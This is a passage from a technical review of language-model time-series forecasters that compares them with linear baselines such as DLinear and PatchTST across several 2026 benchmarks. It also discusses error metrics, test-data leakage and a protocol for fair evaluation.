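The same paper offers a possible reason for the faster start. The team passed Wikipedia text through Qwen-3 and trained a single linear layer to turn the model's internal vectors into curves. The curves matched 686 different real series from a bank of 10,000, compared with 54 when Qwen-3 had random weights. The researchers infer that learning to predict text leaves a network with internal patterns that resemble trends, jumps and cycles. The team also used the curves to forecast, by finding the curve closest to the first half of a series and taking its continuation as the forecast. These forecasts had a lower average error than repeating the last value, but were more accurate in only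 37 per cent of cases.

An ablation of Time-FFM in *Discrete Prototypical Memories for Federated Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) agrees with Tan's earlier results. Time-FFM trains on data held by separate parties who do not share it. Replacing its frozen GPT-2 with small trainable networks lowered the MSE in 20 of 28 cases, with about a tenth of the parameters.

Kumavat, Brunner and Flouris (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting*, include both DLinear and PatchTST as baselines. Their system passes patches through a frozen GPT-2 and then a small trainable network. Pretrained weights beat frozen random ones on every dataset; on ETTh1, the scaled errors were 0.386 and 0.401. Beating frozen random weights is a weak test, because a frozen random backbone had a higher mean absolute error than no backbone on all 17 of Qiu's datasets.

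Across 63 combinations of dataset, window length and horizon, PatchTST had an average rank of 2.83, DLinear 2.87 and the GPT-2 system 3.89. The simple models' lead over the GPT-2 system is not statistically significant, since that would require a difference of 1.32. Even this test is too lenient, because each score comes from one forecast that starts where the training data end. The 63 combinations share only seven starting points, one for each dataset.

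## Language models that are prompted or given text

A prompted language model needs no training on the series, which helps when data is scarce. It can also use text such as a storm warning or a notice of a factory closure, which DLinear and PatchTST cannot. The evidence that prompting helps with numbers alone is weak. Adding text has better support, although few studies separate its effect from that of the rest of the system.

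### Continuing a string of digits

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMTime. LLMTime rescales the series so that most values are below 1, rounds them and drops the decimal point. With two decimal places, 0.123, 1.23 and 12.3 become "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". The spaces make GPT-3 treat each digit as a separate token. Without them, GPT-3 would split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit could change the whole split. LLaMA models already tokenize each digit separately, and adding spaces made their forecasts worse.

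The language model then continues the string. It assigns a probability to each possible next digit, so repeated sampling gives different continuations. LLMTime draws about 20 samples and takes the median at each time step. This limits the influence of a bad sample, but the result need not resemble any of the samples. For example, 0 5 0 0, 0 0 5 0 and 0 0 0 5 each contain a spike, but their median is zero at every time step.

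Gruver and colleagues reported that LLMTime's accuracy was comparable to or better than that of models trained on the target data. It had the best or second-best average absolute error on each of three collections, which contained 29 datasets in total. They suggested that language models favour simple, repetitive continuations, which suits seasonal data. But GPT-4 sometimes forecast worse than GPT-3, and they attributed this to how GPT-4 splits numbers and to its training as an assistant. On the datasets from the Informer paper, the baselines came from the code for Autoformer and FEDformer, two of the transformers that linear models had already beaten.

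### Linear models fitted to a single input window

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, repeated the comparison with stronger baselines. They argued that a zero-shot forecaster should produce a forecast faster than someone could train and run a specialised model, be at least about as accurate as that model, or both. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and several LLaMA models against recent forecasters such as PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeMixer.

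They also trained two linear models, DLinear-S and RLinear-S, only on the window that the language model received. On ETTm2, the task is to predict 192 readings from the previous 384. One window is too short to contain an example of that task, so the linear models learn to predict 96 readings from the previous 96 and make each forecast in two steps. Each example spans 192 readings, so each channel provides 384 − 192 + 1 = 193 overlapping examples, or 1,351 across all seven channels.

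The next table gives the MSE in two tests. The first uses only the last window of each dataset, to reduce computation. The second covers the whole test period but only one channel.

| Dataset | Last window, GPT-4o | Last window, DLinear-S | Last window, RLinear-S | Whole period, GPT-4o | Whole period, DLinear-S | Whole period, RLinear-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | 0.124 | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.216 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
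| Exchange-Rate | 0.289 | 0.117 | 0.137 | 0.182 | 0.111 | 0.127 |
| Weather | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.0024 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

GPT-4o was less accurate than both linear models every time. It was more accurate than N-BEATS, a neural forecaster, on all three last windows, and more accurate than ARIMA, a classical statistical model, on two. LLaMA-3.1-70B was about as accurate as Autoformer and FEDformer, so the original claim holds against the original baselines.

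The last-window test is small. On ETTm2 it consists of seven forecasts for the same two days, and GPT-4o's MSE varied from 0.124 to 0.242 depending on one sampling setting. At a low temperature, which makes sampling less random, the MSE reached 0.917. GPT-4o lost even with the best of these scores, 0.124, so poor settings do not explain the loss. The linear models also had an advantage in that test because they were trained on all channels, while each prompt contained only one. The whole-period test uses one channel and gives the same ranking. Neither table includes the last-value forecast, the natural baseline on Exchange-Rate.

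The language models also failed the speed condition, generally taking longer to produce a forecast than the specialised models took to train and forecast. The linear models were faster than even LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest language model in the study. A language model has to process each channel separately, and the team sampled five continuations for each because a single one was much less accurate. A two-day forecast for Traffic's 862 channels therefore requires 4,310 generated sequences.

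### Sensitivity to noise

Park and colleagues suspected that LLMTime had done well partly because some of its test series were unusually clean. GPT-4 almost perfectly continued curves generated by simple formulas, but its error rose sharply when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1. They suggested that writing numbers as tokens exaggerates small differences. For example, going from 0.500 to 0.499 changes every digit after the decimal point.

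The effect was smaller on eight real series from the Monash archive, a public collection. On the original data, GPT-4 had a slightly lower MAE than DLinear-S (0.696 against 0.707) but a higher MSE. Random noise raised GPT-4's MAE by 5 per cent and LLaMA-3-70B's by 27 per cent, while DLinear-S's hardly changed.

Replacing some values with a constant, to imitate missing data, raised GPT-4's MAE by 31 per cent. This test is harsher than necessary because LLMTime can mark a gap with a word instead of a false number, an ability that Gruver and colleagues counted among its advantages.

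The remedies that Park and colleagues tried did little to improve GPT-4o's forecasts. Smoothing the input lowered its MSE on the last ETTm2 window from 0.124 to 0.110, still well above the linear models' scores. Doubling the history raised the MSE to 0.254, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.180.

### Newer models on numbers alone

These language models are now old, but models from 2026 had similar difficulties. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, a Salesforce team (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 the histories of 10,000 series and asked for the next 30 to 900 values. The table shows each model's mean absolute scaled error relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which scores 1.

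| Model | Short horizons | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |

The team kept only the windows where leading time-series foundation models had done badly. This selection should favour the language models, but they still lost.

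Language models fail at longer horizons partly because they return the wrong number of values. GPT-5.6 Sol returned the requested number in about 40 per cent of medium and long forecasts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in about 2 per cent. The team cut or padded the others. At short horizons almost every output had the right length, but the language models still trailed, so miscounting does not fully explain their poor results. Output length was also a problem in *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), where the language models gave only medians because asking for many quantiles, to express uncertainty, exceeded the output length and caused formatting errors.

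### Knowledge that the history does not contain

Defenders of language models can accept all these results and reply that the tests removed the models' main advantage, which is their ability to use context. A grid operator knows about tomorrow's heatwave and next week's holiday. Language models could use such knowledge too, but they were given only numbers in the benchmarks where they did no better than a regression.

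Suppose a factory uses 100 units of electricity on a working day and none when it is closed, and that half the time the same history precedes a closure. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is then 50, and its squared error is 2,500 every time. Someone who has read the closure notice can forecast perfectly. In general, if y is the future value, x the history and c the text, the text can lower the best achievable MSE by

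E[(E[y | x, c] − E[y | x])²],

where E denotes an expected value. No amount of tuning lets DLinear or PatchTST recover this difference from x alone.

The argument shows that information is valuable, but not that only a language model can supply it. An ordinary regression can include a holiday calendar or a temperature forecast as an extra column. Language models have a clearer advantage when the relevant events are too varied to encode in advance.

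Language models can act on useful information. Liu and colleagues also gave the models a structured description of the values they had to forecast, including the trend, the highest and lowest values, and the position and size of sudden changes. With these descriptions, GPT-5.6 Sol's relative error fell from 0.953 to 0.565 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 1.109 to 0.781. But the descriptions came from the real future values, so the experiment tests whether a model can follow correct instructions. It does not show that anyone could have written the descriptions before those values were known.

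### Forecasting with news and official reports

In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting with text that was meant to be available at the time of the forecast. They first released the benchmark in May 2026 and later added newer models. Mingtian Tan also led the earlier study that removed the language model from three forecasters and found that it gave no benefit on numbers alone.

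A language model with web search collected events for each target, and two other models checked the events' content and publication dates. Experts examined 500 events and found that 1.6 per cent revealed later information, compared with 8.6 per cent without the checks. The forecasters received 14 days of history and predicted the next three or seven days. The benchmark covers 16 language models, but most of the small open ones were not used for the numerical forecasts. The table gives the MAE on standardised data for temperatures in ten American cities and electricity demand in three. The naive forecast repeats the last day.

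| Target and horizon | Claude Opus 5, numbers only | Claude Opus 5, with events | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with events | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 3.0 | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, hourly, 3 days | 0.808 | 0.639 | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.848 |
| Weather, hourly, 7 days | 0.973 | 0.774 | 0.924 | 0.859 | 0.858 | 0.988 |
| Electricity, hourly, 3 days | 0.484 | 0.423 | 0.486 | 0.474 | 0.491 | 0.613 |
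| Electricity, hourly, 7 days | 0.575 | 0.496 | 0.590 | 0.563 | 0.570 | 0.674 |
| Weather, daily high and low, 3 days | 1.016 | 0.707 | 0.769 | 1.032 | 1.035 | 1.067 |
| Weather, daily high and low, 7 days | 1.149 | 0.819 | 0.899 | 1.216 | 1.228 | 1.284 |
| Electricity, daily high and low, 3 days | 0.926 | 0.753 | 0.815 | 1.014 | 1.015 | 1.120 |
| Electricity, daily high and low, 7 days | 1.089 | 0.897 | 0.955 | 1.158 | 1.164 | 1.276 |

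Adding events to the input lowered the hourly weather error of all 11 language models with valid results, at both horizons. On hourly electricity at the three-day horizon, it helped eight of 12 models and made the other four worse. Claude Opus 5 was the only language model to beat both foundation models on all four hourly tasks. It needed the events to do so on weather, but on electricity it nearly matched Chronos-2 from the numbers alone, so newer language models may be catching up with foundation models. More language models beat the foundation models on daily highs and lows, and with events every language model beat both on weather.

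Market prices gave the opposite result. For shares in large companies, forecasting three days ahead by repeating the last price gave an average error of 2.54 per cent, compared with 2.61 per cent for the best of the five language models tested when given events, and 2.69 per cent for Chronos-2. Repeating the last price was also the most accurate method for commodities and at seven days.

The "events" behind the weather result include official weather forecasts. One entry for Boston, for example, gives the Climate Prediction Center's outlook for the next 8 to 14 days. A language model that reads this entry has the output of a specialised weather model, while Chronos-2 has only past temperatures. This is a real advantage in practice, but the comparison mostly measures the value of the official forecast. Some foundation models accept known future values of other variables, as in the *WhatIf-Bench*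 tests, so they could receive the same forecast as numbers.

*LEAF* has no DLinear or PatchTST baseline. A linear model trained on each city's earlier records would be easy to add, since *LEAF*'s 14 days of hourly history are 336 steps, the window length DLinear used in its original comparison.

The benchmark also shows why it is risky to test prompted models on old public data. Given only past prices, Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted whether large companies' shares would rise, fall or stay level the next day with 67 per cent accuracy in 2023 and early 2024, before its training data ended. On later data its accuracy was 37 per cent, while random guessing would give 33 per cent. Tan and colleagues restrict their main tests to periods after the models' training. This restriction is especially important for newer models such as Claude Opus 5, because the weather tests begin in October 2025.

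### A language model that chooses between numerical forecasts

Prompted models can also get the scale of a series badly wrong. In *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prompted four small language models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to forecast from numbers and text. On Time-MMD, a collection of series with matching reports, some of their errors were several orders of magnitude larger than those of a foundation model. The language models mostly predicted a reasonable direction but confused units, such as by treating a percentage as a count.

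In LAFP, the team's alternative, a numerical model (Chronos or TimesFM) generates the forecast values and the language model evaluates them. The numerical model first generates eight continuations for the next stretch of the series, and the language model ranks them by how well they fit the text. The numerical model then completes the chosen continuation to the end of the horizon, and the language model scores the result from 0 to 9. These scores guide the next attempt, and the system selects its forecast after 64 attempts.

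The table shows the results with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. Context is Key is a set of 71 tasks in which the text contains information missing from the history. Its score measures the error of a forecast that covers a range of possible futures, while the Time-MMD score is an MSE. Lower is better for both.

| System | Context is Key, Chronos | Context is Key, TimesFM | Time-MMD, Chronos | Time-MMD, TimesFM |
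|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical model alone | 0.274 | 0.254 | 1.883 | 0.863 |
| Language model scores 64 finished forecasts | 0.277 | 0.256 | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| LAFP | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.744 | 0.772 |
| LAFP without ranking | 0.284 | 0.260 | 0.946 | 0.751 |

The 60 per cent improvement for Chronos on Time-MMD is much less impressive than it looks, because the score for Chronos alone uses one random sample per window, while LAFP selects a forecast near the centre of 64 samples. If a model's uncertainty is accurate, a random sample has on average twice the squared error of the mean forecast. Averaging Chronos's samples could therefore reduce its squared error from 1.883 to about 0.94 without any text. The paper does not report that comparison.

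Context is Key gives a fairer comparison because both systems return 25 samples. Across the four language models, LAFP lowered the error by 4 to 6 per cent with Chronos and 1 to 4 per cent with TimesFM. The best score came from prompting Qwen2.5-7B directly to reason step by step and write the numbers itself, which gave an error 13 to 20 per cent below those of the two foundation models. With the same method, the other three language models did 27 to 134 per cent worse than TimesFM. Having a small language model choose between numerical forecasts is therefore safer than having it write its own, but it also limits what a capable model can contribute.

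Adding misleading sentences from unrelated tasks raised LAFP's error by about 2 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for direct prompting and 29 per cent for step-by-step reasoning. LAFP's smaller increase may be partly because text has little influence on its forecasts anyway. LAFP is slow, taking 98 seconds per Time-MMD forecast with Chronos, compared with half a second for a direct prompt.

### Agents that use forecasting tools

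An agent is a language model that can take several steps, such as searching for information, running code or calling another forecaster. These tools remove some weaknesses of direct prompting. MoiraiAgent, which Liu and colleagues ran with GPT-5.6 Sol, starts from a forecast by the foundation model Moirai-2 and edits it with code. Given the same descriptions of the future, it had a relative error of 0.497, against 0.565 for GPT-5.6 Sol alone, and every forecast had the right length. However, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) found in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* that access to code improved answers to questions about series by up to 10 per cent, but the best agent still got 22 to 34 per cent of the questions wrong.

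*CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents directly with DLinear and PatchTST on 25 datasets. The paper's own agent, which uses the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, can consult outside variables, events, domain knowledge and similar past cases. It can also request forecasts from the foundation models Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai and Sundial. The table shows some of the 24 systems compared.

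| System | Mean absolute scaled error | Average rank of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMTime | 1.668 | 22.00 |
| DLinear | 1.253 | 11.86 |
| PatchTST | 1.103 | 10.53 |
| Chronos | 0.991 | 7.85 |
| MoiraiAgent | 0.896 | 8.23 |
| CastWorld agent | 0.828 | 3.06 |

The CastWorld agent's error is 34 per cent below DLinear's and 25 per cent below PatchTST's, while LLMTime has the worst average rank. But the agent's lead combines the effects of extra data, four foundation models and the language model's decisions. Some tasks also supply the actual future values of outside variables, treating them as perfect forecasts. The comparison doesn't include a simple average of the four foundation models' forecasts, although Xu and colleagues note that combinations of methods did well in the M4 forecasting competition.

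Another experiment in the paper suggests that the resources matter more than the agent's design. Pan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the tools of six rival agents in turn, with the same data and number of steps. With these tools and the team's own, the forecast scores ranged only from 61.9 to 63.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. As complete systems, the six rivals had errors between 0.896 and 1.422.

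The agents' judgement was also imperfect. On 48 shared tasks, GPT-6 Astra revised its first forecast 19 times and four times submitted a revision that was worse than the original. After their first forecast, 12 of 15 language models looked for more information in fewer than a quarter of cases.

An agent that writes code can also train DLinear. If it submits the result unchanged, its accuracy is the same as DLinear's. If it first finds a better window length or normalises the input, it may beat the published DLinear score without any knowledge of the subject. The comparison then measures how well the agent selects and tunes models. This is a useful skill, but the right baseline for it is an automatic search over the same models with the same data and computing budget. Such comparisons often omit costs. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers in which none of the eight on agents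 reported the cost of running them.

### Separating the text from the tuning

An experiment can show that text made the difference only if it changes the text and keeps everything else the same. Pan and colleagues did this on three tasks by removing the outside variables and events from their agent but keeping the history, and error rose on all three. Events contributed more on the retail task and outside variables more on the physical ones. The outside variables are mostly numbers or categories, which a regression could also use, so the retail result is better evidence of the value of reading text.

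*TimeOmni-o1* (2026) isolates the effect of the text more cleanly. It compares two versions of one numerical forecaster, trained on the same series, only one of which receives a description of events. The version without text did worse in every domain, by about 10 per cent on average. Neither better tuning of a baseline nor extra numerical data can therefore explain the gap.

Such a result would be even stronger if the gain disappeared when each series was paired with another series' events, because that would show the gain didn't come merely from having more input. To show that the language model helps, and not only the information, the system would also have to beat a numerical model that receives the same facts as numbers. For *LEAF*, that means giving Chronos-2 or a linear regression the official temperature forecast.

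## How to set up a fair comparison with a language model

Researchers who introduce a language-model forecaster often make several claims at once, and each claim needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The system forecasts well | The system against well-tuned models of several kinds |
| The language model helps | The same system with a small trained network in place of the language model |
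| Pretraining on text helps | The same language model with random starting weights, with both versions fully trained |
| The written context helps | The same system retrained without text, and again with text from the wrong dates |

A system can beat DLinear even if its language model adds little to its accuracy. Time-LLM's published scores were better than DLinear's, but versions of it without LLaMA forecast about as well as the full system.

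The last row needs two controls because even the wrong context can carry useful information. The technical report *$t_0$* (2026), which presents a time-series foundation model, includes an example with numerical context, in which the model forecast German electricity prices using the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of solar and wind output. These forecasts cut the error by 51 per cent. Shifting them by 16 hours roughly doubled the error, which removed nearly all of the gain. But when the team shuffled the hours, the model still did better than with no context, because the shuffled values showed the general level of demand and supply. A researcher who only removed the context would attribute that part of the gain to the hour-by-hour forecasts too.

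Tan and colleagues ran a similar check on news in *LEAF*. They selected events whose expected effect matched the way a market price later moved, and raised the share of such events from zero to 100 per cent in six steps. The forecasting error fell almost linearly as the share rose, with a correlation of −0.967. With news about unrelated companies, the correlation was −0.537, which could easily arise by chance with six points. The models apparently used what the news reported about the company in question. However, the team selected the events using the known outcome, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary news helps.

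Researchers should also retrain the system for each control. If the text only repeated information in the numbers, the system can then learn to get that information from the numbers.

### Two ways of choosing settings for the baselines

Two papers from 2026 show how differently researchers now treat their baselines. *Closing the Loop* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents F-LLM, in which a frozen language model predicts the series one segment at a time. A small network estimates each prediction's error from earlier errors and corrects the prediction before the next step. *InA-Probe* (Gong, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) combines a PatchTST-style encoder with a written description of the task and passes the result through a frozen GPT-2.

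F-LLM always receives 672 time steps in its main comparison. The team copied most baseline scores from two earlier papers. For the models it ran itself, it tried windows of 96, 336, 512 and 672 steps and reported the best result, which protects a baseline from an unsuitable window. It is unclear whether the team chose the window on validation or test data, but choosing on test data would favour the baselines, not F-LLM. The copied scores lack this protection. DLinear's scores on the ETT datasets and Traffic equal the averages from its original experiments, so it apparently had 336 steps of history, half as many as F-LLM.

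Gong and colleagues give every model 672 steps of history, so none has the advantage of a longer history. But a window that suits one model may not suit another. They took the baseline scores from *Adapting LLMs to Time Series Forecasting via Temporal Heterogeneity Modeling* (2025), which introduced TALON, a rival language-model forecaster. DLinear does not appear in the main tables.

The choice of source makes a large difference to PatchTST. The table gives the MSE averaged over the four usual horizons.

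| Dataset | InA-Probe | PatchTST in the InA-Probe paper | PatchTST in the F-LLM paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.413 |
| ETTh2 | 0.338 | 0.417 | 0.330 |
| ETTm1 | 0.333 | 0.387 | 0.351 |
| ETTm2 | 0.252 | 0.289 | 0.255 |
| Weather | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.159 |
| Traffic | 0.383 | 0.397 | 0.391 |

InA-Probe beats the PatchTST scores reported in the InA-Probe paper on all seven datasets, by 2 to 19 per cent. Against the PatchTST scores in the F-LLM paper, it wins on five datasets by 1 to 5 per cent and loses on ETTh2 and Electricity by about 2 per cent. This second result is not a clear win, but it is still respectable because a single InA-Probe model covers all four horizons.

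PatchTST also appears to have been poorly tuned for 672 steps. Gong and colleagues report a second set of scores, for a PatchTST trained only to forecast 96 steps and applied repeatedly to reach the longer horizons. On all four ETT datasets, this version did better than the PatchTST models trained separately for each horizon. On ETTh1, for example, it scored 0.441 against their 0.468, where lower is better. Training a model for the horizon it will be tested on should usually help, so the separately trained models had probably overfitted.

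F-LLM and InA-Probe also report results with the language model replaced. Replacing it with a small feed-forward network raised F-LLM's average MSE by about 9 per cent on ETTh1 and 10 per cent on Weather. Replacing GPT-2 with a linear layer raised InA-Probe's error by 8 per cent on ETTh1, 12 per cent on ETTh2 and 8 per cent on ETTm2, but by less than 1 per cent on ETTm1. These results favour the language model more than the earlier ablations of Time-LLM and CALF did. However, neither F-LLM nor InA-Probe includes a test with a randomly initialised language model or a small transformer as the replacement, so the gain could come from having any transformer in that position.

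Gong and colleagues also tested InA-Probe without its written task description, and the error rose by 0.5 to 6 per cent. The description is the same for every window in a dataset, so it adds no information about any particular window. Retraining the ETTh1 model with the Traffic description would show whether the content of the description matters or whether the model merely benefits from extra constant inputs.

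### Which baselines to include

A baseline is useful when it represents a simpler explanation for a good score. If the new system clearly beats the baseline, that explanation can't fully account for the new system's score.

| Baseline | Simpler explanation that a win rules out |
|---|---|
| Seasonal naive forecast | The system only repeats the daily or weekly cycle |
| Closed-form linear regression on normalised windows | A fixed weighted sum of past values is enough |
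| NLinear | Adjusting a simple model to the latest level is enough |
| DLinear | A simple linear model without normalisation is enough |
| PatchTST | Patches, channel independence and a small transformer are enough |
| The system without its language model | The other parts of the system are enough |
| A current time-series foundation model | Pretraining on numbers works at least as well |

Seasonal naive takes almost no computation and often exposes mistakes in the data or code. On Electricity, the comparison should include one version that repeats the last day and another that repeats the last week, since many customers use less power at weekends. The closed-form regression can't be weakened by poor training, but it still needs a sensible input window.

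DLinear is worth keeping mainly because many older papers report it. Beating only DLinear is weak evidence that the language model helps, because the gain could come from normalisation, from an input window too short for DLinear, or from nonlinearity that any small network could provide.

The version without the language model is the most important baseline for the second claim. It should receive the same information as the full system, including any statistics in the prompt.

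### MASE and CRPS

MSE on standardised data is convenient for the nine standard datasets, but newer benchmarks mostly use two other measures. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's average error by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast on the past data:

MASE = [(1/T) Σₕ |yₙ₊ₕ − ŷₙ₊ₕ|] / [(1/(n − m)) Σₜ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|].

n is the number of past values and m is the length of a season, such as 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle. The first sum covers the T future steps and the second runs from t = m + 1 to n. Suppose m is 2 and the past values are 10, 20, 12, 22, 11, 21. The absolute differences from two steps earlier are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.5. A forecast that is off by 0.5 and then by 1 has an average error of 0.75, so its MASE is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5.

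MASE works better than MSE when the series have very different scales and the reader wants to know how much a model improves on a naive forecast. Like MAE, it also gives less weight to extreme errors than MSE does. It becomes unreliable when a series hardly changes from season to season, because the denominator is close to zero.

Forecasting the median gives the lowest expected MASE, while forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected MSE. For example, a machine might use no power on 60 per cent of days and 100 units on the others, unpredictably. Forecasting 0 every day gives an average absolute error of 40, and forecasting the mean, 40, gives 48, so the zero forecast has the better MASE. Someone buying power for the whole month needs the mean, so MSE is the better measure for them.

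Neither measure evaluates a forecast's uncertainty. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and y is the true value, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score is low when the forecast puts most of its probability close to the true value.

In practice, researchers approximate CRPS from a few quantiles. The 90 per cent quantile, for example, is a number that the true value should stay below nine times out of ten. The error of a quantile forecast at level q is the pinball loss, ρ_q(u) = qu if u ≥ 0 and (q − 1)u if u < 0, where u is the true value minus the forecast. If the forecast for the 90 per cent quantile is 100, a true value of 110 gives a loss of 9 and a true value of 90 gives a loss of 1. CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over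 all levels from 0 to 1. For a single-number forecast, CRPS equals the absolute error.

CRPS is better than MSE when a decision depends on how wrong the forecast might be, such as how much reserve power to keep ready. It also suits language models that produce many sampled forecasts. To compare DLinear or PatchTST on CRPS, researchers should train them to output quantiles. Otherwise the language model may score better just because it forecasts a range of outcomes rather than a single value.

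The usual approximation uses nine quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, so it doesn't test forecasts of extreme values. The released version of t0-alpha, the model in *$t_0$*, returns its 90 per cent quantile when a user requests the 99 per cent quantile. In the team's tests, true values fell below that number only 89.3 per cent of the time. A comparison that is meant to cover rare peaks has to score the extreme quantiles separately.

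### Where PatchTST and DLinear stand on GIFT-Eval

The benchmark *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) makes 97 tasks from 23 datasets by varying the sampling interval and forecast horizon. It tests models on non-overlapping windows from the last 10 per cent of each dataset. It then divides each model's error on a task by the seasonal naive forecast's error and takes the geometric mean of the 97 ratios, so a score of 1 matches seasonal naive.

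The 2024 scores below come from Aksu and colleagues, and the 2026 scores from the *$t_0$* report, published in September.

| Model | Year of score | CRPS relative to seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 2024 | 0.808 |
| Moirai Large | 2024 | 0.593 |
| PatchTST | 2024 | 0.563 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 2026 | 0.516 |
| Chronos-2 | 2026 | 0.485 |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 2026 | 0.467 |
| TimesFM-3.0 | 2026 | 0.456 |

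PatchTST had the best overall score in 2024, ahead of every foundation model in the comparison. Aksu and colleagues trained and tuned it separately on each dataset, while the foundation models forecast zero-shot. By September 2026, TimesFM-3.0 had beaten PatchTST without training on the test datasets, with a score 19 per cent lower (lower is better). The second-best model on the 2026 list, Granite-PatchTST-FM, is a descendant of PatchTST, judging by its name.

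A new system could therefore beat DLinear by 30 per cent on this benchmark and only match a PatchTST from 2024. It would have to beat DLinear by about 44 per cent to match TimesFM-3.0.

The scores from the two years are not strictly comparable. The benchmark's project page, *gift eval*, records a correction to the seasonal naive scores in July 2025, and every relative score depends on them. Most rankings stayed the same, and the correction does not affect comparisons within one year.

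Even 97 tasks are too few to separate models with similar accuracy. Chronos-2's CRPS is about 2 per cent lower than t0-alpha's, yet t0-alpha had the lower error on 43 per cent of the tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 54 per cent. Because the interval includes 50 per cent, this count alone does not show which model has the lower error more often.

### Test data the model may already have seen

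Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. Feature leakage means that the input contains information from after the forecast date, such as a news article with the wrong date. Parametric leakage means that the model learned about the outcome during pretraining.

Parametric leakage can help a language model even if it has not memorised a public dataset. Many articles describe when waves of Covid began and ended, so a model trained on them can infer the rough shape of a series of Covid deaths. A prompt that names the dataset or gives the dates makes this information easier to use. The risk depends on the language model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, before the ETT data were published with Informer, so its training data cannot have included that release. A language model from 2026 may have been trained on the ETT data and on many papers that plot them.

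Time-series foundation models have the same problem. Aksu and colleagues found that the training data of the original TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai partly overlapped with the GIFT-Eval benchmark. Its leaderboard now marks models whose training data include test data. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) lists the Informer and Autoformer papers among GIFT-Eval's sources, so some of the benchmark's series have been public for years.

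The best protection against memorization is to test on data recorded after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. On stock-trend tasks in *LEAF*, language models performed 147 per cent better on average on data from before their cutoff than on later data. Part of such a gap may exist because the earlier period was easier to predict. A model that cannot have memorized the test data, such as a linear regression fitted only to earlier data, can serve as a control. If the regression's error rises by 25 per cent from the earlier period to the later one and the language model's rises by 40 per cent, the change in difficulty leaves a 12 per cent rise in the language model's error unexplained (1.40/1.25 − 1 = 0.12).

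Using new data does not prevent feature leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information from after the forecast date. In the *LEAF* audit, automatic search gave the right publication date for 61 per cent of 500 events. After two more language models checked the events, 81 per cent of the dates were right, but eight events (1.6 per cent) still revealed later information. Five of these leaks were of only one day, which Tan and colleagues consider negligible, but one day is a third of their shorter forecast horizon. Recording each text as it appears, instead of searching for it months later, avoids the problem.

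New datasets can also change the apparent gap between models. The TIME benchmark has 50 datasets, covering 2020 to 2025, chosen to avoid overlap with public pretraining collections. TimesFM-3.0 leads the largest Toto-2.0 model by 4 per cent on GIFT-Eval but by only 0.6 per cent on TIME. The lead could differ because of leakage or because the two benchmarks use different data.

### A worked protocol

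Suppose a team has built a forecaster that passes patches and a short text through a frozen language model whose training data end in December 2025. The team wants to test all four claims. It uses Electricity, so readers can compare the results with older work, and a new dataset of hourly demand in 20 grid zones. For the new dataset, the team has saved a holiday calendar and each day's official weather forecast as it was issued.

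**Data.** The team keeps the usual split for Electricity, with the last 5,260 hours for testing. For the new dataset, the team trains on 2024 and 2025, validates on January to March 2026 and tests on April to November 2026. The validation data also come from after the cutoff, because leaked data could lead the team to choose settings that favor memorization. The customers in Electricity are anonymous and have no matching news or weather, so the team tests the fourth claim only on the new dataset.

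**Models.** The team runs every baseline in the table above. It also trains two versions of the system with all the language model's weights trainable, one starting from text-pretrained weights and one from random weights. On the new dataset, it retrains the system without text, and again with each text replaced by one from another date in the same season. In an additional run, it gives PatchTST and the linear regression the temperature forecasts and holidays as extra numerical inputs. The team checks whether the foundation model was trained on Electricity and, if so, marks the model's score on that dataset and excludes it from the decision.

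**Windows and tuning.** Each trained model, including the version without the language model, gets 40 trials on the validation data. The trials cover F-LLM's choice of windows (96, 336, 512 and 672 steps) and settings such as the learning rate. A second table gives every model's results with a 336-step window, to show how much of any lead comes from the window. Every model forecasts the same test hours, including those in the last, incomplete batch. Equal numbers of trials favour models that use far more computation per trial, so the team also reports the total computation.

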